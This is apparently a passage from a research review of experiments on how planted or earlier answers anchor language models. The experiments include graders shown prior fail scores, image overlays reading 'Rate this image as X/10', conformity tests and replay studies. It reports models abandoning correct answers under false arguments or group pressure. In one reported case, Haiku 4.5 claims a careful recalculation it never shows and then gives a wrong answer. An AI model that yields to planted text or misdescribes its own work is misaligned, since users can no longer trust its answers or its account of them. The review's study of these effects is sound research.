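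Asking for five estimates, which was meant to dilute the anchor's influence, made no clear difference to most models. The interval excludes zero only for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, where the effect was already tiny. Qwen3-8B's index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, but both changes are well within the noise. The extra estimates can also reduce accuracy. In a follow-up with four models and problems that have an exact Bayesian answer, a single direct estimate was off by 5.1 percentage points on average, and the weighted average of several candidates was off by 10.5.

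### Numbers written on pictures

Unlike a factual question, a rating task has no answer to remember, so an anchor may have more influence. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) asked six small models that accept images to score 700 street photographs from 0 to 10 for visual appeal. The models also saw six copies of each photograph, each overlaid with the text "Rate this image as X/10", where X was 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

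The overlaid numbers explained between 18% and 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. When asked directly for a score, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the overlaid number for every photograph whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. This is copying in the strict sense, because the photograph had no effect on the score in those cases. But the overlay was worded as an instruction, such as "Rate this image as 8/10", so the model may only have been following it.

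Three of the six models were also tested with other wordings. "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect, and "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the weakest. The number alone, "X/10", is the purest test, and it had no significant effect on Gemma 4 E4B, the most resistant of the six.

### Graders shown an earlier score

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models, and in an automated process the grader may see the score that an earlier version received. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what such a score does. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

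- C0: the grader sees the task, the text and the grading criteria.
- C1: the prompt adds that the text is a revision.
- C2: the prompt adds that the text is a revision, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and an earlier score.

The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99. They ran each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations. Of these, 185,271 returned a usable score.

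| Model | Change in score, C2 minus C0 (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
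| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | +4.2 |

Scores fell in all of the eight models but Llama 3.1 8B, though two of the drops are too small to matter much. The drop averaged 0.23 even where the unseeded score lay between 3.0 and 4.5, so the result isn't explained by good texts starting near the top of the scale, where they have more room to fall than to rise. None of the eight models is current, so the table is a poor guide to how large the effect is today.

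The experiment doesn't clearly show that the number itself lowered the scores. Every planted score was a fail, and the grader was also told each time that the text was a resubmission. A grader that is stricter with work that has already failed would produce the same results. Separating these explanations would require high planted scores as well, to see whether a 4.8 raises the grade of a mediocre text. Comparing C2 with C1 doesn't separate them, because C2 also adds the attempt number, as Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge.

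Two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 come closer to isolating the effect of the number, because they vary only the planted score, between 1.0 and 3.9. On a piece of creative writing, the average grade was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision wording and 4.36 with an earlier score. The value of that score made almost no difference to the first digit of the grade, which suggests that the grade fell because of the earlier fail rather than the specific number. On a summary, however, each extra point in the planted score raised the grade by 0.27, which is comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27.

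When the prompt warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision data, its grades no longer followed the earlier score, but it still graded a resubmission 0.46 lower than with the same prompt without a history.

Neither response is clearly a mistake, given what the grader was told. The scores were random, but the prompt presented them as real, and a fail from an earlier grader is a reason to look for faults. An index of 0.27 is also within the range that people show when they take advice. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who wants an independent second opinion won't get one from these models if the first score is in the prompt.

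Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested planted labels on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors on its own and 23.0% when told only that it was looking at a revision, but 11.3% when it saw the classifier's label. The researchers planted wrong labels on the other 219 messages. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these correctly on its own, but switched to the planted label on 17 of those 167 when it saw it.

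These planted labels are plausible answers to the question, so this test is closer to checking a draft than any test with a slot machine is. But GPT-4.1 was never given the old classifier's correct labels, which matters for judging the result. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 alone was right on 215 of the 441 messages, or 49%, and the classifier was right on 50%. The classifier's labels were therefore about as good as GPT-4.1's own, and some deference to them was reasonable. The correct labels might have raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the second group by as much as the wrong ones lowered it on the first.

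## Experiments that show or hide the model's own answer

The planted scores and slot machine numbers came from outside the model. In everyday use, the answer a model reconsiders is often its own, from a turn or two earlier. Kumaran and colleagues measured the influence of that answer by leaving it in the conversation in half of their trials and erasing it in the other half. In this design, the model produces the first answer, and the researchers control only whether the model sees it again.

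### The design

Each trial starts with a question about a city's latitude and two options, like the one about Ban Pa Sak. The researchers record the letter the model picks and the probability it gave that letter. They then write a second prompt containing the question, the model's reply and a new message, and vary three things in it:

- The reply shows either the model's letter or "xx".
- The new message says that another model chose the same letter, says that it chose the other letter, or puts "xx" in place of its answer.
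- The message gives this adviser's accuracy as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.

That makes 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 conditions, and each model answered every question once in each. When "xx" replaces the adviser's answer, the adviser's accuracy is irrelevant, so these trials count as having no advice.

A change of mind means the final answer letter differs from the first, whether or not the model could see the first. The baseline is the condition with a hidden first answer and no advice, where changes come only from random sampling and the different wording of the two prompts.

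Psychologists can't run this experiment on people, who remember their first answer and how sure they said they were. A model loses access to its first answer when the text is erased. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model secretly chooses one of ten numbered options. When the prompt only told the model to choose, its answers changed when it was asked repeatedly about its choice. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model assigned about 99.9% of the answer probability to that option. A model that sees only "xx" may still work out the same answer from the question.

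Kumaran and colleagues ran 2,000 questions per condition on Gemma 3 12B, 500 each on Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 150 on OpenAI's o1-preview. None of these models is current. GPT-4o got 93% of the standard questions right, which left too little doubt to study, so the researchers made the questions harder for GPT-4o and o1-preview by moving the wrong option to within 6.25% of the true latitude. Both models then scored about 78%, close to Gemma 3 12B's 75%. The researchers also tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, but it changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it (47.2%) than when the advice disagreed (33.7%). They concluded that it couldn't follow the advice and didn't analyze its results further.

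### How often the models changed their answers

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. These averages cover all three kinds of advice, and most of the changes came after opposing advice. When the answer was shown and no advice opposed it, the model never changed its answer in 24,000 trials. When the answer was hidden and the model received no advice, it changed its answer in about 12% of trials. This figure follows from the averages because the model hardly ever changed its answer after agreeing advice.

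The 12% is an estimate of the redraw rate. A fall from 12% to zero is the largest possible effect on these questions. The zero includes boundary items, where a fresh answer would often have been different.

When the advice opposed its first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed that answer in 85.0% of trials if it was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Showing the answer made the model less likely to change it, but in both conditions the model changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher.

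| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer shown | Average reduction from showing the answer, all advice types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. Without advice, showing GPT-4o its own answer cut the rate at which it changed that answer from 35.2% to 0.7%. When an adviser disagreed, showing the answer did almost nothing to prevent changes. How firmly GPT-4o appears to keep its answer therefore depends on whether the test includes opposing advice.

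### What happened to confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule gives from the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows the average difference, where 0.10 means the model was 10 percentage points too confident and a negative score means it was not confident enough. o1-preview has no scores because the researchers couldn't read its probabilities.

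| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposes | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposes | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

Under Bayes' rule, confidence should not change without advice, so the first two rows show how far it moved. When Gemma 3 12B's answer was hidden, its confidence did not change on average. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as almost perfect calibration, though the match is with the model's own earlier confidence, not its accuracy. When the answer was visible, confidence rose by 21 points. This rise was unjustified, because seeing its own answer letter gave the model no new information.

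Only Gemma 3 12B had a clean baseline. A second prompt with no answer in it was enough to lower GPT-4o's confidence by 15 points. Relative to each model's own baseline, showing the answer raised confidence by about 21 points for Gemma 3 12B, 22 for Gemma 3 27B and 29 for GPT-4o.

The last two rows show why a researcher needs the hidden condition. When an adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 27B ended up within a point of the Bayesian figure with its own answer visible, but 34 points too low with the answer hidden. The near-perfect score comes from two errors that happen to cancel, because the model gives too much weight to both the adviser and its own visible answer. Without the hidden condition, the model would appear to handle disagreement well.

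When its own answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, and 1.1 times as much after agreeing advice. For example, if a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%. At a ratio of 2.58, it would fall to 27% and the model would switch answers. The ratio for opposing advice was 3.4 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.4 for GPT-4o. These ratios need some care in interpretation because they become very large on questions where the correct change is close to zero.

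A further analysis, with 10,000 questions per condition, measured the confidence at which Gemma 3 12B was as likely to switch answers as to keep its own. That point should equal the adviser's accuracy, but it was 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% and 96% for one with 70%. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance on a two-option question, but the model in effect treated that adviser as right about three times in four.

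Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results as hypersensitivity to contradiction and suggest that training on human preferences, which can make models deferential, may be partly responsible. In the hidden condition, however, the adviser's letter is the only answer in the conversation, so nothing there shows the model that the adviser contradicts it. Overestimating every adviser's accuracy is a simpler cause that could explain much of the pattern. If a model with a starting confidence of 75% treated 70% accuracy as 90%, disagreement would lower its confidence by 50 points instead of 19, or 2.7 times the correct amount. Agreement would raise it by 21 points instead of 12.5, or 1.7 times the correct amount. The same overestimate therefore exaggerates the effect of disagreement more than the effect of agreement. It doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the observed ratio for agreement was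 only 1.1.

The adviser's letter is thus a seed too, and only the trials without advice show the effect of the model's own answer by itself.

The effect also occurs with questions that aren't about latitude. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B factual questions with four options and fitted a statistical model that predicts final confidence from initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer was visible. According to the fitted model, seeing its first answer would raise Gemma's confidence from 50% to about 80%. Without refitting, the same statistical model closely predicted Gemma's responses to multiple-choice school maths problems.

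### Two checks on the explanation

Kumaran and colleagues used their even-number task to check whether the model was just copying its earlier letter. The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers they had substituted for its own, but only 8.8% of the answers it had actually given. Both figures are averages over all the types of advice, so they don't isolate the effect of the displayed answer.

Because the task was so easy, the result rules out blind copying only where the model is certain. Seeing a letter could still give that answer a fixed boost, which the model's knowledge sometimes outweighs. Suppose the boost adds 3 points to the logit of whichever answer is shown. On the even-number task, the model might favour the right number by 8 points, so the right number would still lead by 5 and the model would choose it 99% of the time at temperature 1. On a question about an obscure latitude,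 where the model favours the right option by only 1 point, a visible wrong answer would lead by 2 points and the model would repeat it 88% of the time. The same mechanism would therefore look like careful checking on the first task and copying on the second. Even on the easy task, the model kept about a quarter of the wrong answers.

The other check tested whether the model keeps a visible first answer simply because it relies more on the prompt than on what it remembers from training. The first answer is in the prompt, but the model has to recall the latitude of a real place such as Ban Pa Sak. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made up cities with four-letter names, listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, and asked about those. Accuracy was 76%, about the same as before. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was shown.

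The effect therefore doesn't depend on a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory, but it is less clear whether such a conflict contributes to it. The difference was 16 points here and 19 in the main experiment. Kumaran and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable in their text but describe the new one as significantly smaller in a figure caption. The check also doesn't rule out that the model prefers information that is easy to use. To answer afresh, the model has to find one city among 400 and compare its latitude with two options, while its earlier answer is a single letter near the end of the prompt.

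### Hiding an answer from a model under group pressure

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, combined the show-or-hide comparison with a classic test of conformity. A model completed a factual statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Three scripted participants then gave the same wrong answer, and the model completed the statement again. Ni and Zou kept only the questions that each model first answered correctly, which left 476 to 668 per model. In the second round, the model's first answer was either visible, hidden behind the words "(answer submitted)", or absent because the model had not yet taken a turn.

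| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Gave in, no earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Hiding the model's own answer nearly doubled yielding in Qwen3.6-27B and raised it elevenfold in Qwen3.5-4B. Gemma showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Llama, however, yielded more often when the prompt showed its earlier disagreement with the group. Ni and Zou call these comparisons exploratory. Llama's prompt also put its own statements in the model's turns and the group's statements in the user's turns, while the other three models continued a plain transcript. The reversal might come from this difference in format rather than from the model.

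Every first answer was right, so the models were correct to keep it. Seeing that answer made three of the four models more accurate, whereas in the latitude trials without advice it only made Gemma 3 12B more confident. A model's tendency to keep its own answer can thus partly offset relying too much on others. If a developer erases earlier answers to get independent second opinions, the model may just agree with whoever spoke last.

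Ni and Zou also looked at whether a model that gives in still works out the right answer. Each statement depends on an intermediate fact that nobody mentions, which in the example is the country, Spain. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is ready to produce. With the earlier answer hidden, all four models that gave in still had the unmentioned fact among their 100 leading words 25 to 43 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. They must have computed it from the question, since no earlier answer was available. Hiding the earlier answer therefore doesn't stop a model from re-solving the question, at least in part, even when its reply follows the majority. Ni and Zou point out that this doesn't show that the model believed the right answer while giving the wrong one.

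### Hiding replies in longer conversations

An early answer does more harm when the model gave it before it had all the facts. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) showed models a video and revealed clues about an object or event one message at a time. The models replied after each clue, so their early replies were often guesses. Deleting those replies before the final answer raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Deletion also shifts the positions of the remaining text, but accuracy still rose in the five open models when the researchers kept those positions fixed.

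Another test in the same study comes close to measuring whether a model solves the question again. It compared the effect of greying out the video frames that contained the evidence with that of greying out an equal number of other frames. Across seven models, greying out the evidence lowered scores by 13.7 points more than greying out other frames when the models' earlier replies were removed, but by only 5.7 points more when those replies were visible. The models relied less on the video when they could see their earlier replies. This may be partly sensible, since an earlier reply can describe what the model saw.

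The text that replaces a hidden answer also matters. When Suresh and colleagues replaced each reply with "Noted.", four of the six models improved, but the accuracy of Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 20.8% to 7.9%. On 2,126 of 3,218 questions, that model replied "Noted." again, so the placeholder itself had acted as a planted answer. The "xx" in the latitude experiment can't have had such an obvious effect, since the prompt required a or b, but it may have had subtler ones.

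In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of earlier replies matters or only their length. They took 96 replies in which GPT-5.2 had carried over an error, some code or an unwanted approach from earlier in a conversation. They then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. None of the 96 problems came back. Some might have vanished in any fresh sample, because the replies were chosen for their faults, but chance is unlikely to explain why all of them did. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it.

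In the same work, removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy lost on maths problems revealed in stages. In real conversations, however, replacing the model's replies with a placeholder slightly lowered the quality of its answers, because users often refer to something the model wrote.

Other results on hiding are mixed. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested conversations that include images and found that neutralising an outdated answer lowered accuracy in two of three models. Restating the question worked much better, repairing 12.7% to 35.3% of cases and harming at most 1%. Some apparent anchoring may therefore come from the model losing track of what the user asked.

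*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) covers models that get stuck repeating themselves when they revise a text after exact feedback. Removing the earlier drafts and feedback, but not the current draft, made a Llama model 42 percentage points more likely to break out of the loop at the next step, and a GLM model 49 points more likely. Most of the revisions still failed to meet all the requirements, so a model that changes its answer more readily doesn't necessarily get it right more often.

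### What the design cannot separate

Experiments that show or hide a model's answer establish that seeing the answer changes what the model does next, but not whether this happens because the answer is presented as its own. Kumaran and colleagues believe it does, because the effect disappeared when they credited the visible answer to another model.

In the latitude experiment, both versions of the second message told the model that it could change its original answer. This instruction is confusing when the answer is hidden, because a model can't deliberately keep or change an answer that isn't in its context. Some of the difference may also come from how models interpret the instruction.

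This design also doesn't separate bias from a reasonable use of earlier work. Gemma's one-letter answer had no earlier work behind it. But o1-preview reasons before it answers, and if the second prompt contained the letter without the reasoning, the letter summarized work the model no longer had access to. In that case, part of its 24.5-point reduction may be justified. Kumaran and colleagues report how often models changed their answers but not whether the changes made them more accurate, so their results don't show how much harm the reduction did.

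The visible answer is usually the one the model would give anyway. Without advice, Gemma 3 12B repeated its hidden answer in about 88% of trials, so showing the answer could not change its choice in those trials. Any effect on the chosen letter can appear only in the remaining 12%, mostly on questions where the model was unsure. To measure the influence of an answer the model would rarely choose, the researcher must write that answer into the conversation.

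## Experiments that plant an answer in the conversation

Researchers often measure the effect of a planted answer with a method called replay. They save a conversation, change only one part of it, and compare the final answers from the two versions.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, reduced the difference between the versions to a single token. The model reads a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport. Armstrong types "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn and then asks a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The effect of the planted word is

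$$\kappa = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{No})$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers yes to the second question, $q_2$. If the model would answer yes 60% of the time after a planted "Yes" and 40% after a planted "No", $\kappa$ is 0.81. If the planted word makes no difference, it is 0.

In 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the planted word changed the answer to the second question, so a seed can affect questions it doesn't answer. Some of this effect is reasonable, because the main version of the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey, and one answer is a clue to that person's other views.

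The same text doesn't always produce the same answer, even at temperature 0, which is a practical weakness of replay. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced single replies in conversations that had gone badly and checked whether the outcome improved, worsened or stayed the same. They ran 60 of the edits with the largest effects three times each, and only 43 had the same kind of outcome every time. Because a bad conversation may also go better by luck on a second attempt, they replayed 40 conversations without any edit. On average, the edited versions still did better than these unedited replays.

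### Replaying a worked answer

Xinyi Ni used replay in *Position Matters More Than Channel* to study what makes a model give up a right answer. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and were reduced to four options each. Ni first put every question to the model seven times, varying the order of the options. A question counted as "known" if the model got it right all seven times, and as a boundary item if the model got it right three to five times.

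In the replay experiment, the model first answered each question with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni then sent the question again with the note "Another participant says the answer is" followed by a letter. The letter was a tempting wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and the right option otherwise. Some notes also included an argument.

Ni calls the text between the question and the note the prior package. It could be empty, or it could contain the model's own reasoning and answer, the answer alone, a worked solution for a different wrong option, or filler such as "Let me think about this carefully." Ni also ran every package without the note. The table gives results for boundary items, in percent.

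| Text before the note | Right answers lost: no note | Bare wrong note | Wrong note with false argument | Wrong answers corrected: no note | Bare right note | Right note with true argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 | 27.6 | 40.2 | 21.4 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| Model's reasoning and answer | 2.1 | 1.9 | 20.5 | 8.5 | 23.3 | 71.4 |
| Model's answer only | 3.7 | 8.4 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 43.9 | 89.7 |

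Showing the model its worked answer again reduced how often it gave up a right answer after a bare wrong note, from 27.6% to 1.9%. But it also reduced how often the model corrected a wrong answer after a bare right note, from 80.2% to 23.3%. Quoting the same text as another participant's work protected right answers about as well, so the protection did not depend on presenting the text as the model's own.

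Whether replaying the worked answer helps overall depends on how often the notes are right. Suppose a model's first answers are right 75% of the time, and the notes are equally reliable whether or not the first answer was right. At the rates in the table, replay helps overall if fewer than about 58% of the notes are right, and hurts if more are.

Reasons mattered most when the model could see its own work. Adding a false argument raised the yield rate from 1.9% to 20.5%, and adding a true one raised the correction rate from 23.3% to 71.4%. Giving little weight to an unsupported letter and more to an argument is sensible, but it still let false arguments succeed about one time in five. The false arguments were a hard test because Claude Opus 5.5 had written them to be as persuasive as possible.

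The estimates for corrections are imprecise. After subtracting the changes that occur without a note, replay reduced the corrections produced by a bare note by 40 points, with an interval from 15 to 64. With a true argument, the estimated reduction was 7 points, but the actual reduction could be zero.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 also checked 827 questions and disputed the official answer to 11.2% of them, so the tested model may sometimes have been right to abandon an answer that the key counts as correct. On the boundary items whose key passed the check, replay reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 15 points, compared with 22 on all items. It reduced the effect of false arguments by 10 points, compared with 16 on all items, and the interval for the 10-point reduction just includes zero.

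The planted wrong solutions are the closest match to a request to check a bad draft. With no note, on questions the model had first answered correctly, 18.0% of final answers were wrong after a planted wrong solution, compared with 6.9% after filler and 5.2% with nothing planted. The wrong solutions were about twice as long as the filler, but length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model still rejected most of the wrong solutions.

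### Where the planted answer stands in the prompt

Ni also varied the note's position within a single prompt, this time using known questions, which the model got wrong only 0.9% of the time without a note. The note appeared at the end of the system message (which holds the operator's instructions), at the top of the user's message, or between the options and the request for an answer.

A wrong note with no argument attached caused the most errors when it came after the options (21.7%, compared with 10.9% in the system message). When the note included a false argument, the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 67.2% with the note just before the question and 40.4% with it after the options. Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user's message, which changes the channel but not the order of the text, changed the error rate by only 3 to 6 points.

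Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt. The result for arguments held up well, with an error rate of 61.5% when the argument came before the question and 37.4% when it came after the options. The result for bare notes became much weaker, with an error rate of 15.0% when the note came after the options and 13.2% when it was in the system message, so this result may depend on the wording.

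A possible explanation for the reversal, which Ni's experiments don't test, is that a model processes each token using only the text before it. An argument at the start can therefore affect how the model processes the question and options, while "The answer is B" means little until the options appear.

Changing the placement and wording of the note together had a large effect on questions the model otherwise gets right 99% of the time. The error rate was 6.6% with a tentative note from another participant, placed after the options, and 90.0% with a confident note from the session organiser that gave a false argument and was placed before the question. A single figure for how easily a model gives in is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

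When Ni added irrelevant everyday sentences to the bare note, such as "A good soup often tastes better on the second day", the error rate fell by 4 to 7 points. A longer note is therefore not necessarily more persuasive, and an experiment that compares a short seed with a long one needs a control for the extra text.

### Anchoring at rest and protection under pressure

Ni's notes show what happens when something challenges an earlier answer. A model can also stick to a planted answer when nobody challenges it. Huang and Zhang separated these two effects with a replay method called SycoLens. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

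Each replay contains a question, an answer in the model's turn and a line of pushback from the user, followed by a request for a final answer. The control is the same conversation without the pushback. In one example, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it, and Claude Sonnet 5 has judged this morally acceptable. In the control, the model repeats that verdict. When the user adds "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong", it judges the act morally wrong instead.

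The effect of the pushback is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{pushback}} - r_{\text{control}}$$

$r$ is the share of replays in which the model abandons the answer planted in its turn. Anchoring at rest lowers $r_{\text{control}}$, because the model keeps an answer that it would often not give in a fresh draw. Protection under pressure keeps $\Delta$ small, because the pushback adds few changes.

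The abandonment rate in control replays can fall while $\Delta$, the increase in that rate under pushback, rises. Suppose a model abandons a planted one-word verdict in 40% of control replays and 70% of replays with pushback. When the planted verdict includes an explanation, the rates are 30% and 70%. The explanation makes the model less likely to abandon the verdict without pushback, but $\Delta$ rises from 30 to 40 points. A researcher who looked only at $\Delta$ would conclude that explanations make a model easier to sway, although it abandoned the verdict equally often under pushback.

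The moral questions gave a similar result. Huang and Zhang took questions on which a model's answers were divided, planted the verdict it gave less often, and recorded how often it returned to its usual verdict without pushback. The table pools results from nine models. The ratio compares each rate with the rate expected if the model drew a new answer independently of the planted one.

| Text in the model's turn | Planted verdict abandoned, no pushback | Ratio to redraw |
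|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in a memoryless redraw | 79% | 1 |
| Bare verdict | 42% | 0.53 |
| Verdict with an explanation of the model's usual length | 31% | 0.40 |
| Verdict with an explanation twice as long | 29% | 0.37 |
| An answer the model had really given | 33% | 0.42 |

A bare verdict prevented almost half of the changes that a redraw would produce, and an explanation prevented about 60%. With pushback, the length of the planted text had little effect on how often models abandoned these verdicts. The ratios apply only to questions on which a model's own answers were divided. Across all 240 moral questions, most of which the models answered consistently, the corresponding ratios were between 0.75 and 0.88, so a planted verdict had much less effect when a model's own answers already agreed.

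For verdicts that a model usually gives, an explanation reduced the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average. The average was small partly because four of the nine models hardly responded to the opinion even without an explanation. Among the other five, the average reduction was 6.3 points. The reduction exceeded 5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but the explanation made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly easier to sway.

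Most of this protection doesn't seem to come from the arguments in the explanation. Huang and Zhang replaced the explanation with filler of the same length that said the model had thought carefully but gave no reasons. In the four Anthropic models, the filler protected the verdict almost as well as the explanation, with a difference of 2.2 points. Filler without the claim of careful thought protected the verdict less when the user wrote "I don't think your answer is right". Real arguments clearly added protection only for Haiku 4.5.

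The effect also depends on how the user objects. The opposing opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38 points, but "I don't think your answer is right" moved it by only 5. Haiku 4.5 moved 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the challenge. Across ten models, the ranking by response to opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking by response to challenges that named no alternative. A test that uses only one kind of pushback therefore can't establish which model moves least from a planted answer.

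### Planted calculations, right and wrong

Huang and Zhang also used an arithmetic task with an answer key to test whether a model is right to keep a planted answer. Two counters start at $x = 60$ and $y = 10$. In each round, the model adds $y$ to $x$ if $x$ is even and subtracts it if $x$ is odd, replaces $x$ with its remainder after division by 139, and raises $y$ by one, resetting it to 6 once it passes 22. The model must answer whether $x$ is above or below a threshold after a number of rounds, such as 54.

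With this task, the researchers could plant a complete calculation in a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and control whether it was correct. When they planted only the correct final number and verdict, pushback made the model abandon that answer 17 to 32 percentage points more often than in the control. When they planted the full correct calculation, the increase was 4 to 6 points.

Adding only the final number to a verdict shows how the two effects differ. In the control, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned a correct verdict 13.3% of the time when the verdict appeared by itself and 2.4% of the time when the number came with it. Under pushback, the model abandoned the verdict slightly more often with the number than without it.

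Huang and Zhang then changed one round of the calculation and carried the error through to a wrong conclusion. With no pushback, the model abandoned these faulty calculations 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a bare wrong number. When the user pushed back, the correction rate was also lower for faulty calculations than for bare wrong numbers, by 29.2 percentage points after "I don't think your answer is right" and by 41.1 points after "Are you sure?"

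A planted calculation can therefore lead a model to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one, though it keeps wrong answers less often. After the same two lines, Sonnet 4.6 corrected 57% and 38% of the faulty calculations and abandoned only 6% and 4% of the correct ones. In 39% of a sample of its replies, it identified the altered round or that round's true value, and it corrected the answer in all of these, so it may keep correct calculations largely because it checks them.

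In new versions of the task, Sonnet 4.6 was again less likely to give up a wrong answer when it came with a faulty calculation, but the results were too uncertain to confirm a similar effect for correct answers. In these versions, Haiku 4.5 gave up faulty calculations more readily than bare wrong numbers when the user stated an opposing opinion, and less readily when the user only challenged the answer.

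The two models also differed in how they changed answers they had written themselves. Under most kinds of polite pushback, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% in the control, and at least 85% of those replies reached the right conclusion. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. In one case, it had correctly answered "smaller", but after the user disagreed, it announced a careful recalculation, showed none, and gave a new wrong number with the answer "larger". Counting changed answers alone would not distinguish a reply like this from one with new calculations.

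### Planted replies in video tasks

In the video experiments, where clues arrive one message at a time, Suresh and colleagues also replaced the model's earlier replies with answers they chose. A question with seven clues has six earlier replies, so the same wrong answer could appear six times before the model's final turn. The table gives average accuracy over five tasks, in percent.

| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
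|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

Replacing a model's own reply with a wrong answer lowered scores by between 2.2 points (GPT-4.1) and 28.9 points (Qwen3-VL-8B). These losses understate the effect of a wrong planted answer, because the models' own replies were often wrong too. Compared with deleting the reply, planting a wrong answer lowered scores by 7.8 to 35.1 points.

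GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only slightly on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On questions about objects in computer-generated scenes, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 38.6%. On questions about when an action takes place in a home video, it rose from 11.6% to 21.2%, almost the same as when each reply was replaced with "Noted." On that task, the model's own earlier replies lowered accuracy more than the planted wrong answers did.

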